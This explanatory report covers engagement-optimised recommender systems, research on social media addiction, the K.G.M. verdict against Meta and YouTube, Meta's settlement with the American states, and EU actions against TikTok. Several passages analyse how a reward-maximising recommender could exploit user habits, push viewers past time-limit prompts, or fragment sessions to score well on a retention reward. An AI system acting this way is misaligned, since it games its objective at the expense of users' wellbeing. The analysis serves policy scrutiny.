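Some moreishness can be good for people, because posts that are hard to stop watching may also be more enjoyable. Suppose that v rises steadily from 1.5 to 1.9 as the chance of hooking the impulsive self goes from 0 to 1. The user is then best off when that chance is 50 per cent, with 11 posts and a net value of 6 points per visit. Banning every moreish post would reduce the net value to 5. Engagement peaks when the chance is about 90 per cent, with nearly 19 posts per visit, but the net value is then zero.

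The platform in this model doesn't plan ahead. A platform that used RL over many visits would have a reason to stop just short of the point where the user quits, because quitting ends all later rewards. But it would gain nothing by shortening visits further, to the 10-post visit worth 5. Similarly, a reward for return visits, such as Kuaishou's, would fall when a user quit but not during the decline that came before.

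Real users may also tolerate more than the model allows. In the model, a user's reflective self correctly anticipates how a visit will go, but participants in the Allcott experiment slightly underestimated their future use. Someone who makes that mistake may keep returning after visits have stopped being worthwhile. Kleinberg and colleagues also leave out habit formation. If past visits make people want the next one more, the platform can push them further before they leave.

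### The dispute over "addiction"

Allcott and colleagues call the combination of habit formation and self-control problems "digital addiction". Clinicians use "addiction" more narrowly. *Relationships between Depression, Fear of Missing Out and Social Media Addiction* notes that neither of the two main diagnostic manuals, the DSM-5-TR and the ICD-11, lists social media addiction as a disorder.

Researchers usually measure social media addiction with questionnaires adapted from those for other addictions. The Bergen Social Media Addiction Scale is the most widely used and covers six supposed components of addiction: preoccupation, changes in mood, tolerance (needing more for the same effect), withdrawal, conflict with the rest of life, and relapse. Such questions can pick up fairly ordinary experiences. In the Allcott experiment, which used a similar list of questions about phones, 84 per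 cent of participants often or always had at least one of the milder symptoms, and 41 per cent had at least one of the more severe ones.

In the 2026 manuscript *Does social media use show established neurocognitive signatures of addiction?*, Gunschera, Mehrhof and colleagues looked for behavioural signs of addiction. According to one leading theory, repeated use makes people want a drug more and more, even though they enjoy it no more than before. Addicted people may also keep pursuing a drug after it has lost its appeal.

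In two experiments, participants chose whether to make an effort in return for time on an app. The researchers measured wanting as readiness to accept these offers, whatever the effort and the reward, and asked separately how much people enjoyed the app. The first experiment compared TikTok with Netflix among 95 young adults. The second compared 122 people who agreed that they felt addicted to TikTok with 113 who did not. Both groups worked for ordinary TikTok in one part and for a silent, black-and-white version in the other.

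People did not want TikTok more than Netflix. The gap between wanting and enjoyment was larger for TikTok, as the theory predicts, but only because people enjoyed TikTok less. Those who felt addicted did not clearly want TikTok more, and they were no more likely than others to keep working for the spoiled version. None of the three measures was related to scores on the Bergen scale.

These results make a close resemblance to drug addiction less likely, but some of the evidence is weak. The comparison of wanting between people who felt addicted and people who did not provides almost no evidence either way, because the data were only about 1.5 times as likely if the groups were the same as if they differed.

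A more basic problem with the black-and-white test is that removing the colour and sound made TikTok much less enjoyable, yet participants as a whole were just as willing to work for it. The measure of wanting may not have been sensitive enough to detect a change, in which case it could also have missed a difference between the groups. Or everyone, including people who did not feel addicted, may have kept wanting something they no longer much enjoyed. Gunschera and colleagues also point out that they did not test other features of addiction, such as reactions to cues, and that people who feel unable to control their use may still need help.

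In a study published in 2025, Ian Anderson and Wendy Wood surveyed 380 American adults who used Instagram at least once a month. They asked about addiction-like symptoms and how mindlessly people used the app, as Nautilus' *You May Not Need to Slow Your Scroll* describes. According to Scimex's *You're probably less addicted to Instagram than you think*, they concluded that users may overestimate their addiction and that habit explains most excessive use. A second study, with 824 people, examined the effects of calling Instagram use an addiction. Science Media Centre Spain's *Adults who use Instagram a lot overestimate its "addictive" nature* (2025) summarises the finding as a warning that people who overestimate their addiction have more trouble with self-control and feel guiltier.

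The two criticisms are hard to combine. Anderson and Wood compare how addicted people think they are with the symptoms they report, whereas Gunschera and colleagues doubt that symptom questionnaires measure addiction at all. If the questionnaires measure addiction poorly, they are weak evidence that users overestimate their addiction.

Neither criticism much weakens the worry about engagement rewards. In the two-video example, the planning system gained because the habit lasted, and it would have gained just as much if no psychiatrist would call that habit an addiction. The limits in the Allcott experiment also measure unwanted use without requiring a diagnosis. The distinction between habit and addiction does affect what might help, though. Treatment modelled on drug addiction may involve abstinence, while somebody with a habit may do better by changing when and where the app appears on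 their phone.

### What users learn from likes

Psychologists also use reinforcement learning to describe social media users. In this research, the learner is the user, the action is publishing a post, and the reward is the likes the post receives. The recommender learns separately, with the user's engagement as its reward.

Lindström, Bellander and colleagues (2021), in *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement*, analysed more than a million posts by over 4,000 people on Instagram and on three forums about men's fashion, women's fashion and gardening. Their model treats posting like pressing a lever in a laboratory experiment. Posting again quickly takes effort, but waiting means missing out on likes, and the more likes people usually get, the more they miss by waiting. People should therefore leave less time between posts when they are getting more likes. In the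 simulations, the gaps were about 18 per cent longer when likes were scarce than when they were plentiful.

This model explained the timing of posts better than a model without learning for about 70 per cent of the Instagram users. The timing could have another cause, since someone on an exciting holiday may both post more and get more likes. The researchers therefore controlled the rate of likes in an online experiment with 176 people, which confirmed that likes affect how soon people post again.

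However, a later paper, *A computational model of reward learning and habits on social media*, finds that a mixture of reward learning and habit best explains the posting of 2,696 Twitter users. Frequent posters showed more signs of habit. Younger people and women adapted more to likes, while older people and men were more habitual. Hiding like counts might therefore help the most frequent posters least, although the study did not test this.

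In July 2026, Mirea, Chen and colleagues, in *The Reinforcement Effect of Social Media Likes in Depression*, used 17 million posts by 7,736 Twitter users to test whether people posted more on the day after their posts had received more likes. In all three datasets, this link was stronger among people with depression or more depressive symptoms. On average, though, the link was positive in the first dataset, too small to distinguish from zero in the second after statistical controls, and negative in the third. The data are correlational, so they can't show whether depression makes people more sensitive to likes or the reverse.

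None of these studies examined a recommender that learns. Members of a gardening forum could learn from likes even if the forum listed posts by date. Conversely, an RL system can learn to keep someone watching who has never posted or received a like. Research on posting would capture little of that person's use, even if they scrolled for three hours a night.

The two kinds of learning can interact, because a recommender affects how many people see a post and therefore how many likes it gets. A recommender rewarded for long-term activity might learn to show posts to more people when the user who wrote them is about to stop posting. To detect this, researchers would need to know how the platform distributed exposure among users as well as how people responded to likes.

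### Recommenders that discourage long sessions

If engagement rewards encourage compulsive use, engineers could add an objective that discourages it. Two related papers study this idea in simulations where both the user and the recommender learn.

Both give the simulated user two ways of making decisions. The habitual system repeats whatever has paid off before, and the planning system uses a model of the world to look ahead. The user values each action by a weighted average,

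Q = β × Q(planning) + (1 − β) × Q(habit)

so a higher β means a more reflective user. The arrangement resembles the two selves of Kleinberg and colleagues, except that here both systems learn from experience.

Bolis, Livella and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Benefits and Risks*, paired such users with a bandit recommender that chose among four kinds of content and received a reward when the user accepted a suggestion. In the simulated environment, short use did little harm, but prolonged use could lead to bad after-effects. The researchers ran 900 simulations for each setting and counted a user as addicted if they did not follow the best long-term strategy.

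The bandit learned which content the user found most rewarding, and Bolis and colleagues conclude that it could draw people into dependence. More reflective users became addicted less often. When the researchers changed the world so that users could not discover its healthy state, many more became addicted. The researchers didn't test a recommender that discourages compulsive use, although they present the paper as a study of ways to reduce it.

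*Mitigating Problematic Social Media Use through Paired Recommender Systems with Contrasting Objectives* (Livella, Bolis and colleagues, 2026) simulates a recommender with two bandit modules. PutIn earns a point when the user accepts a recommendation and loses one when the user rejects it. PutOut earns a point when the user avoids content and loses one when use is prolonged. In a second version, called paired training, feedback from either module updates both. The researchers ran 200 simulations of 100,000 steps for each kind of user and compared both versions with a recommender made of two PutIn modules.

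| Recommender | What the simulated users did |
|---|---|
| Two PutIn modules | Mostly became addicted if most content was addictive for them; gradually left if most was not |
| PutIn and PutOut | More often combined short use with healthy activities, but many left altogether over time |
| PutIn and PutOut with paired training | Kept up balanced use more steadily, with much less addiction in every group |

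The results held with 16 kinds of content instead of 4. Livella and colleagues say that their approach reduces addiction-like behaviour without sacrificing engagement, but the paper gives no figures for either, so readers can't judge how much engagement a platform would lose. Some addiction also persisted under difficult conditions.

The researchers decided in advance that prolonged use causes harm, which made it likely that discouraging it would help. PutOut penalises long sessions whether or not the user wants them. In the two-selves example, a 14-post visit could be worth 7 or 1 to the user, and a penalty on length would treat both visits the same. It would interrupt both someone halfway through a chess course and someone who had meant to go to bed. The limits that Allcott and colleagues offered avoid this problem because each person sets their own.

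Both papers also use bandits, so they don't show whether a module like PutOut could restrain a long-horizon system, which can earn much more reward from a habit. Such a system might learn to replace one long session with several short ones, which would score well under a retention reward like Kuaishou's.

A live test would have to assign users at random to the ordinary recommender or the one that discourages long sessions. Time on the platform would be a poor measure of success because the new recommender is designed to reduce it. The researchers would need to record use of other apps and devices, since a person who leaves one video feed and opens another has not benefited. They would also have to ask people how much they wanted to use the app, and check whether actual use had moved closer to that amount. Afterwards, they could switch both groups to the same recommender, as Kuaishou could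 have done, to check whether users' habits had changed.

Effects on well-being would probably be small. A test would need about 10,000 survey answers in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a change of 0.04 standard deviations, which is what the limits appeared to produce. If only 2 per cent of people responded, as in Google's satisfaction surveys, the platform would have to ask 500,000 people in each group. Kuaishou or YouTube could do that easily, but outside researchers would need the platform's help. The platform would also need to look separately at its heaviest users, because an average could hide large benefits to the 13 per cent or so who lose more than 100 minutes a day.

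The test could also offer everyone in both groups the limit tool from the Allcott experiment. If the new recommender removed mainly unwanted use, fewer of its users should want limits. If they set limits as often and as tightly as the other group, the recommender would have shortened their sessions without solving the problem they wanted the limits for.

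## Meta and YouTube in American courts: design, compulsive use and the settlement terms

In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent towards a young woman who had used their apps compulsively as a child. In August, as part of a settlement with most American states, Meta agreed to give teenagers on Facebook and Instagram a daily time limit that only a parent can lift, whereas participants in the Allcott experiment chose their own limits. Neither the verdict nor the settlement depended on what the companies train their recommenders to maximise.

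### The K.G.M. trial

The plaintiff, called K.G.M. in court papers and Kaley by her lawyers, was 20 at the time of the trial. She began using YouTube at 6 and Instagram at 9, and told the jury that as a child she was on social media "all day long" (Fortune, 2026). According to CBS News' *Meta and YouTube found liable on all charges*, she described an emotional rush from likes and notifications. She said the apps had contributed to depression, suicidal thoughts and body dysmorphia, a distressing preoccupation with supposed flaws in one's appearance. TikTok and Snap, the company behind Snapchat, settled with her before the trial.

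Kaley sued for negligence, meaning carelessness that causes harm. Her lawyers argued that the apps were badly designed products, regardless of what any post or video contained. They pointed to endless feeds, and Kaley blamed algorithmic recommendations, beauty filters and push notifications, according to The Washington Times (2026).

The defence suggested that her difficulties came from alleged verbal and physical abuse by her parents, as FOX 11's *Jury announces verdict in LA social media addiction trial* (2026) reports. The defence also questioned whether social media addiction is a valid scientific concept, a dispute that the questionnaires described earlier have not resolved. Google added that YouTube is a streaming platform, not a social media site.

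On 25 March 2026, the ninth day of deliberations, the jury found for Kaley. Ten jurors sided with her on every question about negligence and warnings, and two sided with the companies, according to Good Morning America (2026). The jury awarded her $3 million in compensation and, because it found that the companies had acted with "malice, oppression or fraud", another $3 million in punitive damages. It assigned 70 per cent of the responsibility to Meta and 30 per cent to YouTube, so Meta owes $4.2 million and YouTube $1.8 million. Both companies said after the verdict that they would appeal. In June a judge refused to overturn the verdict, as MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026) reports.

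### What the jury decided about the recommender

The jurors answered seven questions on Los Angeles County Superior Court's *Verdict Form — Meta* (2026) and the same seven on its form for YouTube. The first two were whether the company was negligent in the "design or operation" of its app and whether this was a substantial factor in harming K.G.M. The other five concerned warnings, including whether the company knew or should have known that the app was likely to be dangerous to minors and whether its failure to warn them also contributed to the harm.

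None of the questions distinguishes feed ranking from infinite scroll, autoplay or notifications, so ten jurors could agree that Instagram's design was negligent while each had a different feature in mind. KIOS's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026) reports that the jury found the apps "deliberately built to be addictive", but neither form contains the word "addictive", and a company can be negligent without intending harm. The finding of malice, oppression or fraud is more serious than negligence, but it does not identify a feature either.

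The distinction matters because most of these features would work with any ranking or none. A feed in date order can be endless, and an app can send a notification for every like. A claim that the ranking itself was at fault should rest on evidence about the ranking, such as the weights in its score, the reward and horizon if it used RL, or an experiment that changed only the ranking.

Internal goals for time spent are weaker evidence than these. They help to explain why managers keep autoplay, and they may determine which version of the ranking is kept after a test, but they do not show what the ranking model learned to predict or maximise. Facebook's 2018 ranking, for instance, maximised comments and other interactions at a time when Zuckerberg expected time spent to fall. YouTube's case is clearer because the company announced in 2012, at about the time Kaley started using the site, that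 it was changing its recommendations to favour watch time.

*Meta Must Redo User Engagement Data In Mental Health MDL* (Eslinger, 2026) reports that a judge in the states' federal case against Meta ordered the company in February 2026 to supply new data on how long people spend on Instagram and Facebook. The attorneys general had argued that Meta had skewed the figures downwards. Accurate figures would help establish how heavily people used the apps, but would not by themselves show whether a supervised ranker or a long-horizon RL system recommended the content, because either could produce the same total.

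The jury did not have to decide whether either company used reinforcement learning (RL). Kaley was about 12 when Google's engineers published their first paper on RL at YouTube, in 2018, so at least her early use probably came before that system. Facebook's engineers described RL for notifications on Facebook that same year, but she blamed Instagram. RL may have chosen some of what she saw as a teenager, but the verdict does not confirm that.

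### Design or speech

Section 230 of the 1996 Communications Decency Act protects internet companies from liability for what their users post. Kaley's lawyers avoided it by suing over design. The objection is that design and content are hard to separate, because a feed consists of other people's posts and endless scrolling would not hold anyone's attention without them. On this view, a court that punishes a company for how it selects and arranges posts is punishing a decision about which speech to show to whom.

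When it sued to block SB 976, a California law that restricts personalised feeds, Meta (2025) made a version of this objection based on the First Amendment's protection of free speech. It argued that people use its services to share ideas and find information on almost any subject, and quoted the law's own description of social media as "an important tool for communication and information sharing".

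The plaintiffs reply that they want to hold the companies responsible for their own decisions, not for other people's posts. In November 2025 Judge Carolyn Kuhl, who presided over the K.G.M. trial, accepted a version of this argument, ruling that a platform can be liable for its design if that design led to users' exposure to harmful content (ZDNet Korea, 2025). One test of the argument is whether the harm changes when the feature changes but the posts stay the same. For example, a child woken by a notification at two in the morning loses sleep regardless of the notification's content.

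This test works well for notifications and autoplay but badly for ranking, because a different ranking shows people different posts. A rule about the reward would partly avoid this problem. For example, a law against rewarding a recommender for minutes of use after midnight would apply equally to posts about football and politics. It would still change which posts people see, and a critic could compare it to forbidding a newspaper to choose stories that sell copies.

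Courts have also differed over which design features can make a company liable. In 2024 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who heard the states' federal case against Meta, dismissed claims that infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications, like counts and the algorithmic serving of content were themselves unlawful. She let claims about appearance-altering filters, obstacles to limiting time on the platforms, and multiple accounts proceed, according to the Washington State Attorney General's Office in *AG Ferguson statement on defeating Meta's attempt to dismiss his lawsuit*. The Fashion Law's *Design on Trial* (2026), by contrast, interprets the K.G.M. verdict as treating recommendation systems as product decisions for which a company can be liable.

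Judge Gonzalez Rogers also let the states argue that Meta had failed to warn users of known risks. A duty to warn interferes less with speech because the company can leave the feed unchanged, but for the same reason it may achieve little. Participants in the Allcott experiment predicted their own habits quite accurately but mostly did nothing to change them.

### One person and many causes

To answer yes to the second question, jurors had to find that negligence was a substantial factor in Kaley's harm, but not necessarily the only one. Abuse at home may make a child unhappy and more likely to spend the night on her phone, which may then make her unhappier still. The jury could therefore have believed everything the defence said about her parents and still reached the same verdict. The 70/30 split is also a judgement about responsibility and does not come from an experiment.

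Nobody can observe how the same girl would have grown up without Instagram, so researchers compare groups, but a difference between groups doesn't establish what caused one person's depression. Suppose that, of every 1,000 teenagers with troubled homes, 300 become depressed if they use social media lightly and 450 if they use it heavily. If the groups are otherwise alike and heavy use never prevents depression, heavy use accounts for 150 of the 450 cases. But the numbers don't identify the 150, and a verdict about one of the 450 doesn't show how many of the others would have been well without the apps.

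Bloomberg Government's *Meta, Google Found Liable in First Social Media Addiction Trial* (2026) took the long deliberations as a sign of how hard it is to determine how much of a young person's distress social media caused. Verdicts in several plaintiffs' cases would at least show whether juries consistently reach the same conclusion. Kaley's case was the first of several test cases in Los Angeles, chosen from thousands of pending lawsuits, but the next two plaintiffs either settled or dropped their claims, according to Geo News (2026).

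The second trial was to cover the claims of two teenagers, S.J. and K.D.B., against Meta and Snap. The teenagers had already settled with TikTok and YouTube. Meta settled with S.J. days before the trial and with K.D.B. by 30 October 2026, two days after jury selection began. Law360's *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial* reports that Snap settled with both on 2 November, which ended the trial before a jury heard the evidence. These settlements are not evidence for or against the claim that the platforms harmed the teenagers, since a company may settle a weak claim to avoid an expensive trial or a strong one because it expects to lose.

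### The settlement with the states

The states had sued Meta in 2023, alleging among other things that its algorithms deliberately pushed young users into "rabbit holes" to maximise engagement, as The Roanoke Star's *Miyares Joins 41 Attorney's General in Legal Action Against Meta* (2023) reports. No court ruled on that claim. The trial began on 18 August 2026, and on 26 August, before its fifth day, Judge Gonzalez Rogers approved a settlement with 29 states, according to Hunton's *Court Approves Meta Settlement With 29 States* (2026). Meta denied the allegations and admitted no wrongdoing.

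The wider agreement covers 47 states, the District of Columbia and several territories, according to News From The States' *Meta to pay 47 states up to $17.1B* (2026). It does not include Florida, New Mexico or Texas. Florida said it would go to trial. New Mexico had already won a $375 million verdict in a case about child exploitation and consumer protection.

Meta expects to pay the states about $12.2 billion over ten years, rising to $17.1 billion if, among other conditions, other platforms accept comparable restrictions and payments. AEI's *Meta's Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026) explains that accounts giving a total of about $18 billion include a separate agreement with Texas. A law scholar writing in DT Next (2026) puts the guaranteed part at $12.7 billion. Hunton lists about $459 million for older claims over Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy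 that obtained Facebook users' data, and $75 million for the states' costs, which together bring the $12.2 billion to roughly $12.7 billion.

The table combines the main design terms for under-18s from *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026), Meta's announcement and the privacy group EPIC.

| Term | Who can change it | What it restricts or alters |
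|---|---|---|
| Two hours a day across Facebook and Instagram | A parent | How long the recommender can act |
| No access to feeds from midnight to 6 a.m. | A parent | When it can act |
| No push notifications from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. or in school hours, with exceptions such as direct messages | On by default | When the app can call users back |
| Prompts after every 15 minutes of continuous use, and at 60 and 90 minutes a day | Not stated | How often something interrupts a session |
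| A switch to turn autoplay off | The teenager; a parent can make "off" the default | What happens when the user does nothing |
| Hidden like counts | A parent, in Hunton's account | How others' reactions appear |
| No filters that imitate cosmetic surgery | Nobody | What users can do to their photos |
| A feed in date order, from accounts the user is connected to | The teenager; a parent can require it | How the app chooses posts |

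Meta must also improve its detection of users under 13, tell parents how long their children spend on its apps, and respond to 90 per cent of teenagers' reports of harmful content within six hours. Several of the settlement's terms restrict features, including notifications and like counts, that the judge had removed from the states' direct claims in 2024. The settlement therefore gave the states some changes they might not have won at trial.

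### The terms as engineering

In a reinforcement-learning system, the time limit and the night block reduce how often the system can choose an action. The notification rule removes one action at certain hours. Prompts, autoplay switches and hidden like counts change how users respond to what they see, which is part of the transition function. None of these settlement terms changes the reward. If Meta's ranking uses supervised learning instead, they do not change its predictions or weights.

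The optional feed goes further because it replaces personalised ranking altogether, but somebody has to switch to it, while the time limit applies unless a parent removes it. The scholar in DT Next calls some of the terms particularly significant because they change the default and don't rely on users to find a setting. By that reasoning, the optional feed is one of the weaker terms. A teenager who has trouble putting the phone down at night is not especially likely to choose a duller feed. California's list of terms includes no requirement about the signals used in personalised ranking, which some of the EU's demands address.

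### An engagement policy with two hours a day

The two-video example can show how a time limit affects a long-horizon system. Each visit now stands for a whole day, while the discount factor of 0.9, the chance of forming the habit and the ratios between watching times stay the same. The habit therefore doubles daily use of V, unless the limit caps it at 120 minutes. The table gives discounted minutes for three teenagers.

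| Daily use of V without the habit | Always V | Always A, no limit | Always A, two-hour limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 minutes | 400 | 629 | 629 |
| 90 minutes | 900 | 1,414 | 1,029 |
| 110 minutes | 1,100 | 1,729 | 1,086 |

The limit makes no difference for the first teenager, whose habit takes up only 80 minutes a day. It reduces the system's gain from the second teenager's habit but does not eliminate that gain. V is the better policy only for the third. If a teenager uses V for v minutes a day, always showing V is worth 10v and always showing A is worth (0.8v + 216) / 0.28. The two are equal at v = 108, so a two-hour limit removes the incentive only for teenagers who would use the apps for at least 108 minutes a day without any habit. In the Allcott experiment, adults spent an average of 153 minutes a day on six apps combined, including web browsers and YouTube.

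If YouTube, TikTok and Snap agree to similar terms, Meta's limit drops to one hour, and the threshold in this example falls to 54 minutes. The stricter limit would remove the incentive for many more people. It would also interrupt more teenagers doing something they valued, because both limits apply equally to compulsive use and to use driven by a new interest.

A limit on minutes can also change which content earns the system the most reward, because it favors content that earns more per minute. Suppose the reward counts likes and comments as well as time. A calm feed holds a teenager for 150 minutes and earns 1 point a minute, while a provocative feed earns 1.4 points a minute but tires the same teenager after 100 minutes. Without a limit, the calm feed earns more, 150 points to 140. With a two-hour limit, the calm feed earns only 120 points, while the provocative feed still earns 140.

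A planning system could also learn to keep users watching past the prompts. If a fifth of users stopped at each 15-minute prompt and nobody stopped in between, sessions with the two-hour limit would average about 62 minutes. If showing the most gripping video just before each prompt cut the share who stop from a fifth to a tenth, the average would rise to about 85 minutes. A system rewarded for the rest of the session could discover this by trial and error, without any representation of what a prompt is.

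A reward for return visits, such as Kuaishou's, would favour splitting the two hours into short visits. Twelve visits of 10 minutes produce many more returns than one long visit, and none lasts long enough to trigger the 15-minute prompt, though the prompts at 60 and 90 minutes would still appear. The ban on notifications in school hours makes this pattern harder to start, but it doesn't stop a teenager from checking the phone out of habit. Since a parent can lift the limit, a system could still gain from a habit strong enough to make a teenager plead for more time.

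These consequences depend on assumed rewards, and nobody has shown that Instagram's recommender behaves this way. Some of the effects may also be too small for a system to learn. The DT Next article warns of a simpler risk, that teenagers will move to other apps or to direct messages. Participants in the Allcott experiment shifted about half of the time they saved to other phone apps. The conditional payments partly address this risk by giving the states a reason to press TikTok and YouTube to accept the same restrictions.

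Meta has committed to the time limit and the night block for five years, or ten if its competitors sign on. An independent auditor will review its compliance each year for the first five. NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026) quotes a promise of "expansive access to information and resources", though the DT Next article asks what this will include in practice. An auditor who checks only that the app closes after two hours would miss every effect in the examples above. To find them, the auditor could compare what Instagram shows teenagers just before a prompt with what it shows the same teenagers at other times, and ask Meta what its ranking models are optimized for.

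## TikTok and the EU: election manipulation, addictive design and rabbit holes

Meta's settlement with the American states restricts when teenagers can use Facebook and Instagram, but doesn't change the signals used for ranking. In November 2026 the European Commission, which enforces the EU's rules for large platforms, went further with TikTok by suggesting that the company stop using viewing time to recommend videos. This would change the recommender's objective. The Commission had already opened cases over the use of TikTok in a Romanian election and over features it considers addictive.

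### What is public about TikTok's ranking

TikTok's main feed, For You, plays one video after another, many of them from accounts that the user doesn't follow. The fullest public description of how it chooses them is several years old. In *How TikTok Reads Your Mind* (2021), Ben Smith of The New York Times described an internal document called "TikTok Algo 101". The company confirmed that it was genuine and said it was for non-technical staff. In simplified form, each video's score is

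P(like) × V(like) + P(comment) × V(comment) + E(playtime) × V(playtime) + P(play) × V(play)

where each P is a predicted probability, E(playtime) is the expected viewing time, and each V is the value TikTok places on that reaction. The feed shows the videos with the highest scores. The company's ultimate goal was to add daily users, and it pursued this through retention and time spent.

This is supervised ranking, with no term for what the user does on later visits. TikTok could still increase retention by adjusting the values until a version of the feed brought more people back, which is the kind of selection Krueger and colleagues studied.

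The document also proposed two ways to limit repetition, since someone who sees too many videos of the same kind may get bored and close the app. One was to subtract points for a topic the user had already seen that day, and the other, called dispersion, was to space similar videos out. This gives the company a commercial reason to vary the feed for users who get bored, but not for those who keep watching.

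*Monolith* (Liu, Zou et al., 2022), a paper by engineers at TikTok's Chinese parent company, ByteDance, describes a system that keeps the company's models up to date by turning users' actions into training examples as they arrive. Every few minutes, the system copies the parts of the model that change most often to the live service, whereas older systems might wait a day. In a live test on an advertising model, this real-time training improved predictions. The model learns sooner how people react, but it still only predicts reactions and receives no reward for later visits.

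No public document establishes that TikTok uses reinforcement learning in its main feed, though ByteDance may do so without having disclosed it. But a supervised system that updates quickly can also produce a series of recommendations that looks planned. Suppose a teenager lingers over three sad videos after school, the model updates within minutes, and by bedtime the feed contains a dozen more. The system chooses each video based on its latest predictions, and would do so even if the videos had no effect on the teenager's mood.

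### The duties in the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA) places its strictest duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. TikTok has 170 million, according to the European Commission's *Midday press briefing from 06/02/2026* (2026). Article 34 requires these platforms to assess, at least once a year, the systemic risks their services create, including risks to elections, minors and people's physical and mental well-being. They must examine how their recommender systems influence those risks and how people might manipulate the service with fake accounts or automation. Article 35 requires them to reduce the risks with reasonable, proportionate and effective measures.

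Under Article 38 they must also offer at least one version of each recommender that doesn't use profiling, meaning the automated use of personal data to predict things such as a person's interests.

None of these articles forbids a particular objective, so a platform may rank by viewing time if it properly assesses and effectively reduces the resulting risks. Platforms publish their assessments along with independent audits, but Scott and Jahangir caution in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (2026) that these documents don't address whether companies are keeping users safe.

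When the Commission suspects a breach, it can issue preliminary findings, a formal statement of its provisional view. The company may then inspect the evidence, reply in writing or offer changes. Only a later decision of non-compliance establishes a breach, and the Commission can then fine the company up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, cites a report that ByteDance hoped for as much as $186 billion in revenue in 2025, which would put the maximum fine at about $11 billion.

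### The Romanian election

On 24 November 2024 Călin Georgescu, a far-right candidate who had trailed badly in the polls, won the first round of Romania's presidential election. The country's Constitutional Court annulled the vote on 6 December, two days after the president declassified intelligence documents that described a coordinated campaign for Georgescu on TikTok. According to those documents, about 25,000 accounts became very active in the two weeks before the vote. Nearly 800 of them had been created in 2016 and had done little before those two weeks.

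The Commission opened proceedings later that month. It is investigating whether TikTok properly assessed and reduced the risk that coordinated or automated accounts would exploit its recommender, and how the company handled political advertising and paid political content.

The 2021 formula suggests how such an exploit could work. If thousands of accounts like a candidate's video and comment on it, a model trained on those reactions may predict that other people will too. The video's score would then rise, and For You would show it to strangers. The troll farms on Facebook copied posts that had already succeeded with real people, whereas a network like the alleged one would fake the success. Neither method requires the post to contain a false claim or the recommender to plan ahead.

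The declassified documents describe activity on TikTok but do not measure how many votes it changed. Georgescu also had real supporters, whose likes would have raised his videos' scores even without the fake accounts. TikTok could remove the fake accounts' reactions from its logs, recalculate the scores and count how many genuine users would still have received the videos. This would estimate how much the fake accounts increased the videos' reach, but not how they affected votes.

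TikTok replied that it had protected the integrity of its platform in more than 150 elections, that it had given the Commission extensive information, and that it does not accept paid political advertisements. Both this investigation and an earlier one into TikTok were still open in May 2025, according to БНТ Новини's *ЕС обвини ТикТок в нарушаване на правилата за дигитална реклама*, a report by Bulgaria's public broadcaster. By November 2026 the Commission had accused TikTok of five breaches, on advertising transparency, researchers' access to data, addictive design, the protection of minors and rabbit holes, but none of the accusations concerned the Romanian election.

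### Addictive design at TikTok and Meta

The European Commission issued its preliminary findings on TikTok's addictive design on 6 February 2026. The Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) lists the features at issue as infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and a highly personalised recommender. According to IT-Online's *European Commission calls out TikTok's 'addictive' algorithm* (2026), the Commission said that TikTok had disregarded important signs of compulsive use, including how long minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it.

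Kuaishou's engineers counted people opening the app more often as a success, but the Commission treats the same behaviour as a possible sign of harm.

A Commission spokesman said at the February briefing that 7 per cent of children aged 12 to 15 spend four to five hours a day on TikTok, and that it is by far the most used platform after midnight among those aged 13 to 18. These figures are good evidence of heavy use, and a child using it that late is probably losing sleep. They don't separate the effect of the recommender from that of autoplay or notifications, or show how much of this time the children would like to give up.

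The Commission suggested that TikTok disable infinite scroll over time, introduce effective breaks, including at night, and adapt its recommender. It considered the existing time-management tools too easy to dismiss and said that parents need time and skill to use the parental controls. TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" and promised to challenge them, according to Business Standard's *EU charges TikTok over addictive design* (2026). Cecilia Isola, a researcher at the Italian foundation SERICS, told Stokel-Walker that the process after earlier findings had taken a year or more. The Commission has not yet announced a final decision.

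In July the Commission told Meta to change the addictive design of Facebook and Instagram, according to The Straits Times' *EU tells TikTok to change ‘harmful’ For You feed*. This demand has the same legal form as the TikTok case and is not an order. In early December *EU-Strafe droht*, in the German newspaper inSüdthüringen, still described the Commission's view of Meta as preliminary. TechCentral.ie's *Meta bows to EU pressure, pledges two-click reporting of illegal content* reports that the concerns include personalised recommendations and autoplay, and that Meta disputes the allegations. The same article describes a separate case over reporting tools, which the Commission agreed to resolve without a fine after Meta promised to simplify them. TikTok could seek a similar outcome, though giving its main feed a new objective would be a much larger concession than adding a new reporting button.

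### The November findings

On 6 November the European Commission published *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, which describes a "rabbit hole effect" in which the feed recommends more of one kind of content the more a user interacts with it. For example, someone who repeatedly watches or likes videos about losing weight gets more of them. The Commission believes this repetition can increase anxiety, worsen existing eating disorders and make people less satisfied with their bodies.

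Investigators analysed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists, psychiatrists and experts in system design, according to *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* (Martin, 2026). They chose videos that were legal and within TikTok's rules, such as those in the "what I eat in a day" trend. A moderator reviewing these videos one at a time would find nothing to remove, so the case depends on the effect of seeing hundreds of them.

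The Commission also obtained internal documents and data from TikTok, but officials said they had enough information without the exact algorithm. That is reasonable for the claim about exposure, because an investigator can observe whether similar videos keep arriving after a user has asked for fewer. The claim about harm is harder to establish, because someone who is already unhappy may look for sad videos and would perhaps find them on any platform. The Commission keeps its testing methods secret so that platforms can't game them, but this also prevents outsiders from checking the results. Amnesty International's *European Commission must urgently enforce landmark law to stop TikTok’s addictive harms* (2026) says that the organisation's research has repeatedly found rabbit holes in the For You feed.

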